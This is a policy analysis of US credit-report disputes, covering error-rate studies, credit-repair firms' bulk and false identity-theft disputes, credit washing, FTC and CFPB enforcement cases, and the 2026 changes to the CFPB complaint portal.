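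The researchers also tried to question 78 people who had said that a loan or card account wasn't theirs. Of the 51 they reached, 14 (27%) now recognised the account or thought that it might be theirs. The FTC gives the share as 18% because it divides by all 78. The interviewers' script suggests that such mistakes can happen when a report lists a card under a name the holder doesn't recognise, or a loan under the company that collects the payments. Clearer account names might have prevented these disputes, but penalties for dishonesty wouldn't have.

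Of the 84 people who still thought they were right, 38 planned to keep disputing, 42 planned to give up and four hadn't decided. The 42 were abandoning 93 disputes, for reasons that fit the filing rule from the first section. For 57% of these disputes, people saw little to gain because the matter was unimportant, it wasn't hurting their score, or they weren't looking for credit. They cited a lack of time or too much effort for 32%, and little hope of success for 10%. People doubted whether the entry was wrong in only 3%. A bureau will therefore often be mistaken if it takes silence after a rejection as a sign that it was right.

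Of the 121 people, 49 said the bureau had never told them the result of their dispute, and 16 couldn't remember. Another 27 recalled a notice but no explanation. The interviewers suspected that some people had thrown the notice away as junk mail, so these figures don't prove that bureaus broke the law. Either way, consumers can't supply missing evidence if they don't know it was missing. The FTC recommended that the bureaus improve their notices but judged the sample too small to support any request for new legislation.

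Most corrections lasted. The researchers pulled new reports for 202 people whose entries a bureau had changed, and found that a removed item had reappeared for two of them. One man's score had risen 31 points, to 607, when a bureau removed a collection debt and another disputed item. The debt then reappeared, with its balance up from $487 to $817, and erased the gain. He said nobody had notified him, and he thought disputing it again would be a waste of time. In the other case, a telephone company's account was removed and came back as a collection debt.

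The FTC's 1% rate for removed items returning is much lower than the 13% in an earlier survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The FTC's figure deserves more weight because it came from comparing the actual reports, while the survey asked people whether removed items had returned. But the FTC found only two cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

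### The industry's lower figure

A year before the FTC's study, one funded by the bureaus' trade association found a much lower error rate. In *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, Turner, Varghese and Walker (2011) of the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a private research group, found that disputes moved only 0.51% of reports into a better risk tier. They concluded that "consequential inaccuracies are rare".

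That 0.5% is a share of reports, while the FTC's 5%, which people often compare it with, is a share of people. In the FTC study, 52 of 1,001 people (5.2%) moved up a tier on 65 of 2,968 reports (2.2%). The rates differ because most of those 52 people had a tier-changing error on only one of their three reports. The rate per report estimates the chance that a lender buying one report at random gets one with such an error, and the rate per person estimates a consumer's chance of having one on any of their reports.

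That leaves a gap between 0.5% and 2.2%, and the table shows where it opens up.

| | FTC | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,001 | 2,338 |
| Reports reviewed | 2,968 | 3,876 |
| Reports on which people saw a potentially material error | about 19% | 12.1% |
| Reports on which they disputed one | 19.3% | 5.4% |
| Disputed reports that a bureau changed | 70% | 86% |
| Reports with a higher score afterwards | 6.6% | 3.1% |
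| Reports that moved up a tier | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Participants in the study by Turner and colleagues read their reports alone, with a written guide, and had to file their own disputes. Fewer than half of the reports with a potentially material error led to a dispute about such an error, even though the researchers sent reminders and offered extra incentives. In the FTC study, 239 of the 263 people who saw such an error confirmed mailing their dispute letters. PERC (2013) argued that the written guide made disputing easier without skewing the sample, and said that the effect of coaching was still an open question.

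When people had their dispute letters written for them, bureaus changed 70% of disputed reports, compared with 86% without help. But they changed 13.4% of all reviewed reports, compared with about 4.7% without help. Reducing the effort of filing seems to have brought in weaker disputes along with many more successful ones. This comparison isn't a clean experiment, since the FTC sample also contained more people with low scores, who have more errors to find.

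Turner and colleagues tried to close the gap by assuming that people who saw an error but didn't dispute it would have done as well as those who did. That raises their 0.5% to about 1.2%, with an upper bound of 1.7%, still below the FTC's 2.2%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the studies' use of different credit scores and tiers. Turner and colleagues argue that the studies agree in practice, since both found that errors with a large effect on scores are uncommon. That is fair as a statement about reports, but if the FTC's sample was representative, 5.2% of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, or about ten million people, might have got a cheaper car loan.

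### What newer data would have to show

All of this evidence is old, and the FTC's percentages shouldn't be quoted as today's error rates. The FTC's participants filed their disputes around 2011, and the handling of disputes has changed since. By the end of 2013, according to the FTC, consumers could upload documents online and e-OSCAR could pass them to furnishers, though the CFPB later found that Equifax's agents had ignored most of the uploads. The 2015 report was the last one that Congress had ordered. Turner and colleagues warned in 2013 that without repeated measurements nobody could tell whether accuracy was getting better or worse.

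Repeating the FTC study would update the error rate but wouldn't test the bureaus' claim about abuse. The FTC sampled people and helped them look for errors, while the bureaus' claim is about the disputes they receive. Testing that claim would require a random audit of those disputes, including the ones that bureaus discard unread. Independent reviewers would need the furnisher's original paperwork, the consumer's documents and any court records to decide each case on the evidence instead of on whether a furnisher replied. The audit would be slow and expensive, but a few thousand cases would be enough to estimate the share of valid disputes to within a few percentage points.

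Such an audit would still miss errors that nobody disputes. To account for those, Turner and colleagues proposed adding false entries to people's credit reports and seeing how many they notice.

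## How credit-repair companies game the dispute process

The credit bureaus blame many of the bad disputes they receive on credit-repair companies, which charge people with poor credit to challenge the negative entries on their reports. Some of those entries are wrong, and disputing them is useful. But finding the errors takes research, and clients usually want every negative entry removed, so it's easier for the companies to dispute the accurate entries too.

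The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Turbo Solutions Inc* (2022), a civil complaint that the FTC authorised, describes the method in detail. Turbo Solutions, a Houston company that traded as Alex Miller Credit Repair, charged up to $1,500. It allegedly sent credit bureaus letters challenging most or all of a client's negative entries without evidence. It advertised "The 3 Round Burst", three rounds of letters lasting 30 to 40 days each, about as long as a bureau has to investigate.

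Such letters can work even if every debt is real, because a bureau must delete an entry that it can't verify. Suppose a firm disputes a client's ten accurate negative entries with all three bureaus, three times each, for a total of 90 disputes. If the furnisher misses the deadline or has lost the paperwork in only 2% of them, and these failures are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is 84%. The true chance would be lower, because the same furnisher answers all three bureaus and its failures cluster. Still, a single deletion gives the firm something to show the client. A bureau may drop repeat letters as frivolous, but the firm can easily reword them. Some firms also complain to the CFPB in their clients' names, which the next section covers.

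It is unclear how often the letters succeed. The Justice Department alleged that Turbo's unsupported disputes rarely if ever led a bureau to change anything, but it was suing over broken promises and so had a reason to stress the failures. The bureaus' own deletion rates don't show how often unsupported disputes succeed, because they also count valid ones. A firm that collects its fee in advance is paid whether or not its letters work.

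### The identity-theft block

In an ordinary dispute, the entry stays on the report while the bureau investigates. Congress created a faster remedy for victims of identity theft in 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), a bureau must hide an entry within four business days of receiving four things:

- proof of the consumer's identity
- a copy of an identity-theft report
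- a list of the entries that she says came from the theft
- her statement that they don't relate to any transaction of hers

The bureau must promptly notify the furnisher of the dispute. If a woman's ex-husband borrowed in her name, whether she gets a flat this month can depend on how quickly the bureau does so.

An identity-theft block can also help people who lie, because the bureau hides the entry before anyone has tested the claim. A man who does owe a hospital bill can supply his own driving licence, fill in a form on the FTC's IdentityTheft.gov website, list the debt and sign the statement, and his request will look like a victim's. A bureau may refuse or lift a block if it reasonably determines that the consumer requested it in error, misrepresented a material fact, or received goods, services or money from the transaction. But the blocking provision sets no deadline for checking,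 so a false block that nobody questions could last until the debt is old enough to drop off the report.

Credit-repair firms are well placed to file these claims. According to the complaint, Turbo let some people enrol by sending their Social Security number and a copy of their driving licence, so the firm already held most of the proof of identity a bureau would need.

Claiming identity theft has also become easier. CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, points out that the FTC stopped requiring a police report for an identity-theft complaint in April 2017. The change helped real victims, some of whom would have had to report a relative to the police, but it also meant that dishonest filers no longer had to lie to an officer.

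Complaints to the FTC then rose from about 650,000 in 2019 to nearly 1.4 million in 2020, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2021 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2021). The pandemic probably explains much of that rise, since thieves were claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names. But the FTC found patterns in the complaints from early 2021 that suggested large-scale fraud, and it began to prevent users from downloading or printing suspect complaints. A person can't meet the conditions for a block without a copy of the report, so this measure is effective against false claims, but it also denies a block to any real victim whom the FTC's software flags by mistake.

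### When a failed appeal still pays

The first section's model assumed that an appeal is worth something only if it succeeds. A block breaks that assumption because the filer benefits from it even if the bureau later lifts it. Let D be the gain from this provisional relief. A person then files when

q × B + D > c

Suppose a man has a $6,000 card debt that his bank has written off, and he wants to borrow $25,000 for a car over five years. The lender would charge him 17% interest, or $621 a month, with the debt on his credit report, and 10%, or $531 a month, without it. A credit-repair firm charges him $1,000 to file a false claim that the debt came from identity theft.

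The bureau blocks the entry on the fourth business day. He applies for the loan the following week, and the lender sees a clean report and approves him at 10%. Five weeks later the bank proves that he made the purchases, and the bureau restores the entry. His appeal had no chance of succeeding, so q is zero. But he keeps the loan and saves $90 a month, or about $5,400 over five years. With D at $5,400 and c at $1,000, he comes out $4,400 ahead.

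Accurate review deterred bad appeals in the first section, but it doesn't deter this man because he never expected his dispute to succeed. To stop him, reviewers would have to catch his false claim before the lender pulls his report. A large enough or likely enough penalty would also deter him, but if the authorities punished only one false claimant in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $440,000.

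Making the block slower or weaker would reduce D for real victims as well as liars. A real victim who needs the same car has the same $5,400 at stake, and she loses it if her bank's false entry stays visible for another five weeks. The speed and strength that attract liars also make the block useful to her. A two-day check would serve her better than a longer wait, provided it could distinguish her from a liar.

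### TransUnion's figures on credit washing

The credit industry calls the removal of accurate negative entries *credit washing*. The most widely quoted numbers come from TransUnion's *What is credit washing?*, which uses the bureau's own data. Lenders charge off (write off as unlikely to be repaid) 31% of the accounts that people open after getting an entry hidden by claiming identity theft, and they do so early. The rate is 6% for people with no hidden entries.

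TransUnion describes the group with the 31% default rate as people who made false theft claims. But a bureau can't know that every claim was false, so the group presumably includes real victims. If victims made up 30% of the group and defaulted at the ordinary 6% rate, the default rate among those who made false claims would be about 42%. In that respect, 31% may understate the risk.

The comparison group creates a larger problem in the other direction. Most people without hidden entries have never had a charge-off, so they were always safer borrowers. People whose charge-offs stayed on their reports would be a fairer comparison. They would also default more often than average, though lenders who saw the charge-offs would turn many of them away. The gap between 31% and 6% therefore doesn't measure how much harm the hiding does.

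Other TransUnion figures support this reading. Lenders initiate 97% of charge-off suppressions ("suppression" is the bureau's term for hiding an entry), sometimes as part of a settlement with the borrower. Accounts opened after these suppressions carry similar risk, although most of these borrowers presumably never claimed to be victims. A past default seems to predict another default whether or not the borrower lied.

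The headline totals also mostly count suppressions that consumers did not initiate. According to TransUnion's *The Dirt on Credit Washing*, lenders suppressed 10 million charged-off accounts in the first half of 2025. If lenders' 97% share held in that period, consumers' own claims accounted for only about 300,000 more, some of them valid. TransUnion also estimated that 5% of US consumers, or roughly ten million people, had charge-offs suppressed for "atypical reasons" in 2025, according to the trade publication PaymentsJournal. That is far more people than false theft claims could explain.

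The 3% figure may understate how many suppressions consumers set off, because TransUnion's lender-initiated category includes disputes that timed out. Credit-repair firms send letters in bulk partly in the hope that a deadline will be missed. The data would be more useful if TransUnion reported timeouts separately.

Consumer-initiated suppressions of charge-offs were six times as high in August 2025 as in January 2024. Suppressions under a separate protection for survivors of human trafficking were more than 90 times as high in December 2024 as a year earlier. TransUnion gives no counts for either, and use of a rare remedy can grow that fast with relatively few new claims. Some of the new claimants under the trafficking protection may be survivors who had only just heard of it.

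TransUnion has a commercial interest in these numbers. In November 2025 it launched a product that scores people on their history of hidden charge-offs, so that lenders can review them by hand, cut their credit limits or charge them more. TransUnion distinguishes credit washing from correcting inaccurate data, which it calls an important consumer protection (Crowdfund Insider, *TransUnion Addresses Challenge of Credit Washing with Fraud Detection Solution*, 2025). But the score relies on patterns of suppression, which also appear in real victims' files. A woman who got her ex-husband's loans hidden could face a lower credit limit for using the remedy. TransUnion also deleted a far larger share of disputed items than its competitors did in 2021, so some of the washing it now helps lenders detect may have happened through its own disputes department.

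### Four enforcement cases

Government cases against credit-repair firms contain many accusations and few findings, because most of them settle or are still open.

| Company | Sued | What the government alleged | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo Solutions | 2022 | Baseless disputes, advance fees, and false theft reports that clients didn't know about | Permanent ban on claiming that it can repair credit; theft reports still only alleged |
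| The Credit Game | 2022 | False information to bureaus, advance fees | Lifetime ban from credit repair, by agreement |
| Financial Education Services | 2022 | Worthless credit repair sold through a pyramid scheme, costing consumers over $213 million | Limits on conduct and over $12 million for refunds, by agreement |
| Credit Glory | 2026 | False theft reports that clients didn't know about, advance fees, nearly $200 million taken from consumers | Temporary restraining order |

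In the newest case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Credit Glory LLC* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona froze the assets of a network of related companies and their five principals on 4 August. He found "good cause to believe" that they had filed or encouraged theft reports for people who weren't victims and had taken in at least $172 million in net revenue. This is a preliminary standard, and he applied it before hearing from the defendants because a warning might have let them move their money. The FTC also alleges that some clients didn't know about the theft reports.

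According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, the FTC also alleges that Credit Glory bought Google ads aimed at people looking up their debt collector or creditor, and that its telemarketers sometimes let callers believe they had reached that company. The Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers*, a reprint of the FTC's announcement, adds that some ads targeted soldiers who owed money to military-related creditors such as the Army & Air Force Exchange Service. If this is accurate, some clients had called only to ask about a debt. They paid a dollar, supposedly to verify their identity, then usually several hundred dollars, and then recurring charges. The FTC says that neither the disputes nor the theft reports improved their scores.

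The Turbo case has been open for more than four years, and the FTC still listed it as pending in August 2026. In 2022 a federal court in Houston permanently barred the company and its chief executive from claiming that they could improve credit scores, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Restrictions on Credit Repair Company to Protect Consumers*.

A client who didn't know about a theft report in her name is a victim of the firm. Knowingly filing a false report is a crime, as the FTC warned consumers again in January 2026, according to Space Coast Daily's *FTC* (2026). She hasn't committed that crime, but she may have to explain the report to a bureau or an investigator. She may also lose a valid dispute. If nine of her ten negative entries are accurate and one belongs to a stranger, a letter disputing all ten makes the real error harder for a clerk to spot. After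 three rounds of letters from the firm, the bureau may treat her own careful letter about that entry as a repeat.

Refunds return little of the money customers lost. Michael and Valerie Rando, who operated The Credit Game, agreed to give up property and to an $18.9 million judgment, which the FTC partly suspended because they couldn't pay it all. The FTC later sent $3.5 million to 9,224 people, about $380 each. In the case against Financial Education Services, which charged up to $89 a month, the FTC sent $10.9 million to 443,048 people in March 2026. That was less than $25 each and about 5% of the losses the FTC had alleged.

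Several of these firms also sold business opportunities, so shutting one down doesn't stop the people it has already recruited. The Randos allegedly offered clients a kit for starting their own credit-repair operation. Financial Education Services recruited clients as agents, most of whom lost money, according to the FTC. A January 2026 settlement banned another group from selling credit-repair programmes and business opportunities after an alleged $50 million in losses (National Law Review, *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps*, 2026).

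### A law aimed at the fee

The Credit Repair Organizations Act, which took effect in 1997, prohibits anyone from making misleading statements to a bureau about a consumer's credit. It also prohibits credit-repair firms from taking any payment before they have fully performed the service. Violations of the payment ban are easier to prove, because a bank statement is enough to show that a firm charged a client's card on the day she signed up, while proving that a dispute is false can require the original loan papers. Clients must also get a written contract and three business days to cancel.

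The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule is stricter for services sold by phone. The seller can't collect payment until the promised period has ended and the client has a credit report that proves the results and was issued more than six months after them.

These payment rules change which clients a firm would want. Suppose it costs $50 to send letters for a client who pays $1,000. A firm that collects in advance earns $950 from every client, however hopeless the case. A firm that collects only on success breaks even when the chance of success is 5%, so it should turn away clients with a lower chance. It would then screen out bad disputes at its own expense before they reach a bureau.

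But a firm paid on results earns as much from a wrongful correction as from a valid one. If bureaus often delete accurate debts because a furnisher didn't reply, disputing those debts remains profitable, so the law's effect on gaming depends on how well the bureaus check disputes. The six-month wait is particularly useful against abuse of the identity-theft block. If a firm's false claim hides an entry for only five weeks, the firm can't show that result six months later, so it can't lawfully charge for it. The client could still use those five weeks to get a loan. Dutch lawmakers have also tried to discourage agents by limiting their fees, as a later section describes.

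Most of the accused firms' business models would not have worked under the rule, and many of the firms apparently ignored it. Turbo's Instagram account told clients not to miss their monthly payments. All four firms in the table allegedly charged in advance. Credit Glory had done so since 2016, according to the FTC. Financial Education Services had been operating since at least 2015 when the agency sued it in 2022.

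The older cases end with firmer rulings but show the same trouble. In *Federal Trade Commission v. RCA Credit Services, LLC* (2010), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled for the FTC on six counts without a trial, found for it separately on a seventh, and issued a permanent injunction. In the largest case, the CFPB sued Progrexion, a credit-repair marketer, and an affiliated law firm over early fees. A court ruled against the companies, and in 2023 they agreed to a $2.7 billion judgment. DSNews, a mortgage-industry publication, reported that the companies were insolvent, so the CFPB would have to see whether its victims' fund could pay their clients.

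In these cases, the forbidden business stayed profitable for years at a time, and most of the money was gone when the government won. Financial Education Services gave up about 6% of what the FTC said it had cost consumers. A firm that expects to lose that share, seven years later, has little financial reason to wait for its fee. Repeat cases can't prove that the act has failed, though, because nobody can count the firms it stopped from opening, and the number of lawsuits also depends on how hard the agencies look.

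The act remains one of the FTC's better tools for recovering money. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the power the agency had used for decades to win refunds directly in federal court. Courts can still order refunds for breaches of the act because the law treats them like breaches of an FTC rule. But the agency has fewer people to bring such cases. About 250 employees left in fiscal year 2025, and Congress cut its 2026 budget by about 10%, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). The inspector general listed false theft complaints as a top challenge in 2021 but no longer does.

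The FTC has begun to pursue payment processors that serve foreign scammers. The same approach could work against credit-repair companies, because a processor can see a company's recurring charges and refund requests long before a court does.

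## The flood of complaints at the US consumer finance regulator

A consumer who loses a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the CFPB online, by phone or by post. The legal basis for this second-level channel dates from 2003, when Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to help people who had disputed an entry and still thought it was wrong. The CFPB must send their complaints to the bureau, which must check whether it met its legal duties the first time and report what it did. Between January 2024 and June 2025, about 52% of the 4.6 million complaints that the CFPB sent to the three bureaus were of this kind.

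The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, usually within a day, and doesn't decide who is right. The company has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it asks for longer. So if the nurse complains that a credit bureau left another woman's hospital bill on her report, the same bureau reviews its own decision. But the CFPB can see the answer, and the public can see part of it. The credit bureau must label each answer, for example as "closed with non-monetary relief", which usually means it changed the report, or "closed with explanation", which means it didn't. The CFPB publishes these outcomes for each company.

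### From 352,400 complaints to 6.6 million

The table shows how many complaints the agency received about all financial products, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total and almost all of the growth. Published counts differ because they cover different sets of complaints. The annual report counts 5.8 million about credit or consumer reporting, including those about furnishers and smaller reporting companies. About 5.1 million of these concerned Equifax, Experian or TransUnion. In June 2026 the CFPB wrote of "more than five million" credit reporting complaints, up more than 3,700% from about 150,000 in 2019. That percentage fits only the 5.8 million figure. News reports of "over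 4 million" probably rely on the public database, which omits complaints that companies returned as suspected fraud.

The number of people complaining is much smaller than the number of complaints, because a submission that names four companies counts as four complaints. In 2020, people with credit-reporting complaints filed an average of 3.4 each. At that rate, 5.8 million complaints would come from about 1.7 million people, fewer than 1% of Americans with credit files. By comparison, the bureaus changed at least one disputed item for 21% of participants in the FTC's study. The volume alone therefore doesn't show that most complaints are baseless. The growth in complaints is harder to explain by genuine errors, since credit reports can't have become 38 times less accurate in six years.

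The CFPB attributes the growth partly to credit-repair firms, influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI agents that file on people's behalf. It also reports that more people use the portal, they name more companies each time, and more of them return to file again. It doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

Repeat complaints can be a sign of abuse or of a bad answer to the first complaint. In its January 2022 report, the CFPB found that repeat filers' share of credit complaints had risen from 35% in 2019 to over 50% in 2021, when many people weren't getting a substantive reply. The credit bureaus could return a complaint as a duplicate if it contained nothing new, but they returned fewer than 1% of complaints for this reason.

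The portal also offered consumers more than the bureaus' own channel did. They could reach every company involved with one form, and the CFPB was watching and expected the bureaus to investigate complaints as if they were disputes. Anyone who knew this had reason to skip the first level, whether or not their claim was valid.

Differences in complaint rates between states suggest that organised filing plays some part. In 2025, Georgia had one credit-reporting complaint for every 23 residents and Vermont had one for every 670. Credit bureaus are unlikely to make 29 times as many errors per resident in Georgia. But people with poor credit have more entries to dispute, so a gap would probably exist even without credit-repair firms.

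Industry estimates of abuse are much higher. In an article for the US Chamber of Commerce, Mullins (2026) said, without giving a source, that 95% to 98% of portal complaints to the bureaus come from credit-repair organisations. If that were true of 2025, ordinary consumers would have filed at most 255,000 of the 5.1 million complaints. The bureaus reported closing 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief that year, so at least 1.8 million of those would have been for credit-repair clients. That would mean that many of the credit-repair complaints were valid, that the bureaus deleted accurate data on a huge scale, or that much of what they reported as relief was not relief.

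### What the filters catch

The CFPB screens complaints before it forwards them. In 2025 it judged about 8% of credit-reporting complaints "not actionable". In its December 2025 report, the CFPB says it forwarded fewer complaints than it received mostly because of its efforts against third parties who hide their involvement and others who misuse the system.

Companies can then return a complaint without answering it, which the CFPB calls an administrative response. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. They also returned 302,200 as duplicates, which the CFPB leaves out of its totals.

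One of the three bureaus, which the CFPB doesn't name, accounted for more than 90% of the fraud returns, or at least 423,000. If each bureau received about 1.7 million complaints, this one returned about a quarter of its complaints as fraud, while the other two together returned at most 47,000 out of 3.4 million, or 1.4%. Many people complain about all three bureaus at once, so the true rate of fraud should be similar at each. Either that bureau rejected many honest complaints, or the other two answered many fraudulent ones. That bureau is probably Experian, because the CFPB's December report found that Experian's administrative responses had increased while its grants of relief fell.

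The public database leaves out complaints that companies return as fraudulent or as sent by unauthorised third parties. So when a credit bureau wrongly returns a consumer's complaint on these grounds, the complaint is missing from the data outsiders would use to check the bureau's filter.

The bureaus have overused such a filter before. During 2021 they mostly stopped giving substantive answers, and they didn't respond at all to complaints in which they suspected a third party was involved. The CFPB's January 2022 report concluded that they had relied on "speculative criteria". Among covered complaints, which came from people who said they had already disputed the entry, the share that ended in relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. The CFPB (2023) later concluded that the bureaus had failed to review most of these complaints because of unsubstantiated suspicions, and that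 they had moved some complaints to their dispute channels without reporting the outcomes.

The bureaus screened complaints partly by looking for similar wording, as they did with direct disputes, a practice that worried the House subcommittee. The CFPB pointed out that, without contacting the consumer, a bureau can't easily tell whether a template was used by the consumer or by a credit-repair firm.

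According to Clyburn, Equifax then reversed its approach in May 2022, one week after the subcommittee opened its investigation, and began to assume that every portal complaint came from the consumer or an authorised representative. All three bureaus went back to answering most complaints in 2022. They had tightened their filter in 2021 and dropped it within months of public criticism, so it reflected policy at least as much as evidence about who was filing.

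### Three bureaus, three relief rates

Relief rates recovered after 2022 and then diverged. The table combines ProPublica's analysis of federal data with figures from the CFPB's December 2025 report.

| | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed with relief | Mostly kept up with volume in 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | Steady until summer 2025, then about half the old rate by October |
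| Complaints where the bureau confirmed an earlier dispute, January 2024 to June 2025 | About 37% | About 90%, then higher | About 30% |
| Typical response time, same period | About 40 days | Nearly 60 days | About 40 days |

The same complaint can therefore succeed at one bureau and fail at the others. An anonymous Texan told the CFPB that a fraudulent account was still on their credit report despite earlier disputes. Equifax granted relief, but TransUnion and Experian didn't.

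There are four proposed explanations for the falls in Experian's and TransUnion's rates. Consumer advocates blame weaker enforcement. In February 2025 the CFPB's new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered a stop to nearly all of the agency's work, and the agency later dropped actions against TransUnion. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that the bureaus make an effort only under pressure from a lawsuit or a regulator. The timing fits this explanation, as do Equifax's record under its consent order and the rise in rates after the CFPB's critical report in 2022. But Experian's rate collapsed while the CFPB was suing it over its handling of disputes, so a lawsuit alone wasn't enough to prevent the fall.

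The bureaus point to abuse. More bad complaints would lower the relief rate even if a bureau treated valid ones exactly as before, but this dilution can explain only part of the change. The CFPB's total complaint volume roughly doubled in 2025. If Experian's complaints had also doubled and every extra one had been worthless, its relief rate would have fallen from 20% to 10%. For dilution alone to cut the rate to 1%, its complaints would have had to grow twentyfold. Dilution is a more plausible explanation for the halving of TransUnion's rate, though Equifax presumably faced much the same surge and its rate held up.

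TransUnion offered a third explanation, telling ProPublica that it now redirects third-party complaints with too little documentation to "a more appropriate" internal channel. Some of those complaints may still lead to corrected reports, but the bureaus don't publish the results of their internal channels, so outsiders can't count the corrections.

The fourth explanation is inconsistent labelling. In June 2026 the CFPB disclosed that companies had used different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief", and the totals suggest that the differences are large. If Experian granted relief in under 1% of cases, nearly all of the 2.1 million closures with relief in 2025 came from the other two bureaus. Assuming each bureau received the same number of complaints, those two granted relief in about 60% of theirs. It is very unlikely that the error rates in the bureaus' reports differ that much.

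Labelling may explain much of the difference between the bureaus, but it explains a sudden fall at one bureau only if that bureau changed its labels at the time. That remains possible for Experian, which didn't answer ProPublica's specific questions about the decline. For TransUnion, weaker enforcement and rerouting could both be factors, because a bureau that expects less scrutiny is freer to move complaints out of public view.

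The CFPB emphasises that relief went up. Closures with relief rose about 60%, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025, but complaints roughly doubled, so the average complaint became less likely to succeed.

### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The bureaus and their trade group, CDIA, had long asked the CFPB to send people back to the dispute process. Experian argued in July 2025 that it shouldn't have to answer individual CFPB complaints. On 4 and 5 February 2026, a week after another letter from CDIA, the agency added three pages of notices that people must click through before complaining. The notices tell consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. People must also attest that their complaint is truthful and provide identifying details.

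Requiring attestation is unlikely to deter many bad complaints. The CFPB's form already required people to attest and to disclose any third party by January 2022, but complaints have grown more than sixfold since 2021.

The CFPB announced further changes on 24 June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). People who open an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number. The CFPB also issued a manual with standard definitions of the closure categories, which should make relief rates easier to compare. It plans to check postal addresses and is considering new categories for returning complaints from people who haven't disputed first and from users who appear to be abusing the process.

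Supporters of the changes say the flood hurts honest consumers too. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, Joann Needleman, a lawyer at Clark Hill, says duplicate and boilerplate complaints are burying real disputes. David Pommerehn of the Consumer Bankers Association accuses credit-repair firms of posing as individual consumers. A firm that does this wastes the credit bureaus' staff time and may be filing for people who never agreed to it.

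One opponent, Dean Kaplan, runs a debt collection agency in California. He expects the login checks to deter legitimate complaints without meaningfully reducing frivolous ones, and he worries about older people and people who file from libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the notices also appear before complaints about mortgages and other products, and that the CFPB hasn't explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate concern.

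The two-factor login adds a few minutes to filing for most people and much more for a few. It won't stop a credit-repair firm whose clients cooperate, because a client who has paid $1,000 will readily read out a code from her phone. It should hinder bots that file in the names of people who know nothing about it, because each account needs a working number. People without a mobile phone can still complain by phone or post, if they know they can. CDIA also asked for limits on complaints per phone number and on filing for several consumers from one internet address. Those limits would burden people who share phones or use library computers much more than the login does, and the June announcement included neither.

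On 14 August the agency also stopped publishing what consumers wrote, according to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026). For over a decade, people could choose to have their accounts published in the database. The CFPB argues that these narratives are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they needlessly harm companies' reputations. It keeps the older narratives in an online reading room and still collects new ones for its own use and for other agencies.

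The complaint narratives were useful even though, as the CFPB rightly says, complaints aren't a random sample of customers' experiences. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes using them repeatedly to find patterns of misconduct, and Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, argues that financial companies are losing valuable intelligence too. Public narratives would also have helped to test the industry's own claim, because anyone could have counted how many complaints shared the same wording and how often the bureaus granted relief to those that did.

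### Testing the rule to dispute first

It makes sense to require people to use the first-level channel before the second. Courts do the same, and a bureau can't review its handling of a dispute it never received. The rule also fits the 2003 amendment, which covers people who appear to have already disputed. Philip Bohi of the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, described the notices as a way to send credit disputes to the proper channels.

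But someone has to check whether a person has already disputed the problem with the credit bureau, and the records conflict. Since 2020, about 90% of consumers with the relevant types of complaint have told the CFPB that they had already tried to fix the problem with the credit bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's confirmation rate caught up with the rate consumers reported in 2024 and was higher in nearly every month after that.

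If consumers were routinely lying, Experian should have found few earlier disputes too. Some people may have disputed with one bureau and assumed that covered all three, and others may have counted a phone call as a dispute. The bureaus' records could also be incomplete, because a bureau may not have logged disputes it discarded unread. Experian's figure might be a default answer rather than the result of a search.

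If the CFPB lets the bureaus return complaints as undisputed based on their own records, Equifax could return about 630 of every 1,000 complaints, TransUnion about 700 and Experian hardly any. Of every 1,000 consumers who complain, 900 say they had already disputed the information with the bureau. If they are all telling the truth, Equifax would wrongly reject at least 530 of their complaints, and TransUnion at least 600. The CFPB previously said that companies can't reliably verify earlier disputes, according to ProPublica, but it is now working with the bureaus on what information would help them do so.

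Mullins proposes a better test, which is to require a tracking number from the earlier dispute. The nurse would enter her number, so neither side would have to rely on memory or the bureau's search. The bureau would have to issue the number as soon as a dispute arrives, before any filter. Otherwise a person whose letter the bureau mistook for a credit-repair firm's would get no number and could not complain about the mistake. People who dispute by post would need a substitute, such as a certified-mail receipt.

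Even a perfect record of earlier disputes wouldn't separate valid complaints from bad ones. Credit-repair firms already send bureaus several rounds of letters, so they can easily show that they disputed first. The rule mainly blocks people who didn't know they had to do that, and it delays everyone else. If the nurse waits 45 days after her dispute and the bureau then takes the full 60 days to answer her complaint, she will wait 105 days in total, and she may have needed the car months earlier.

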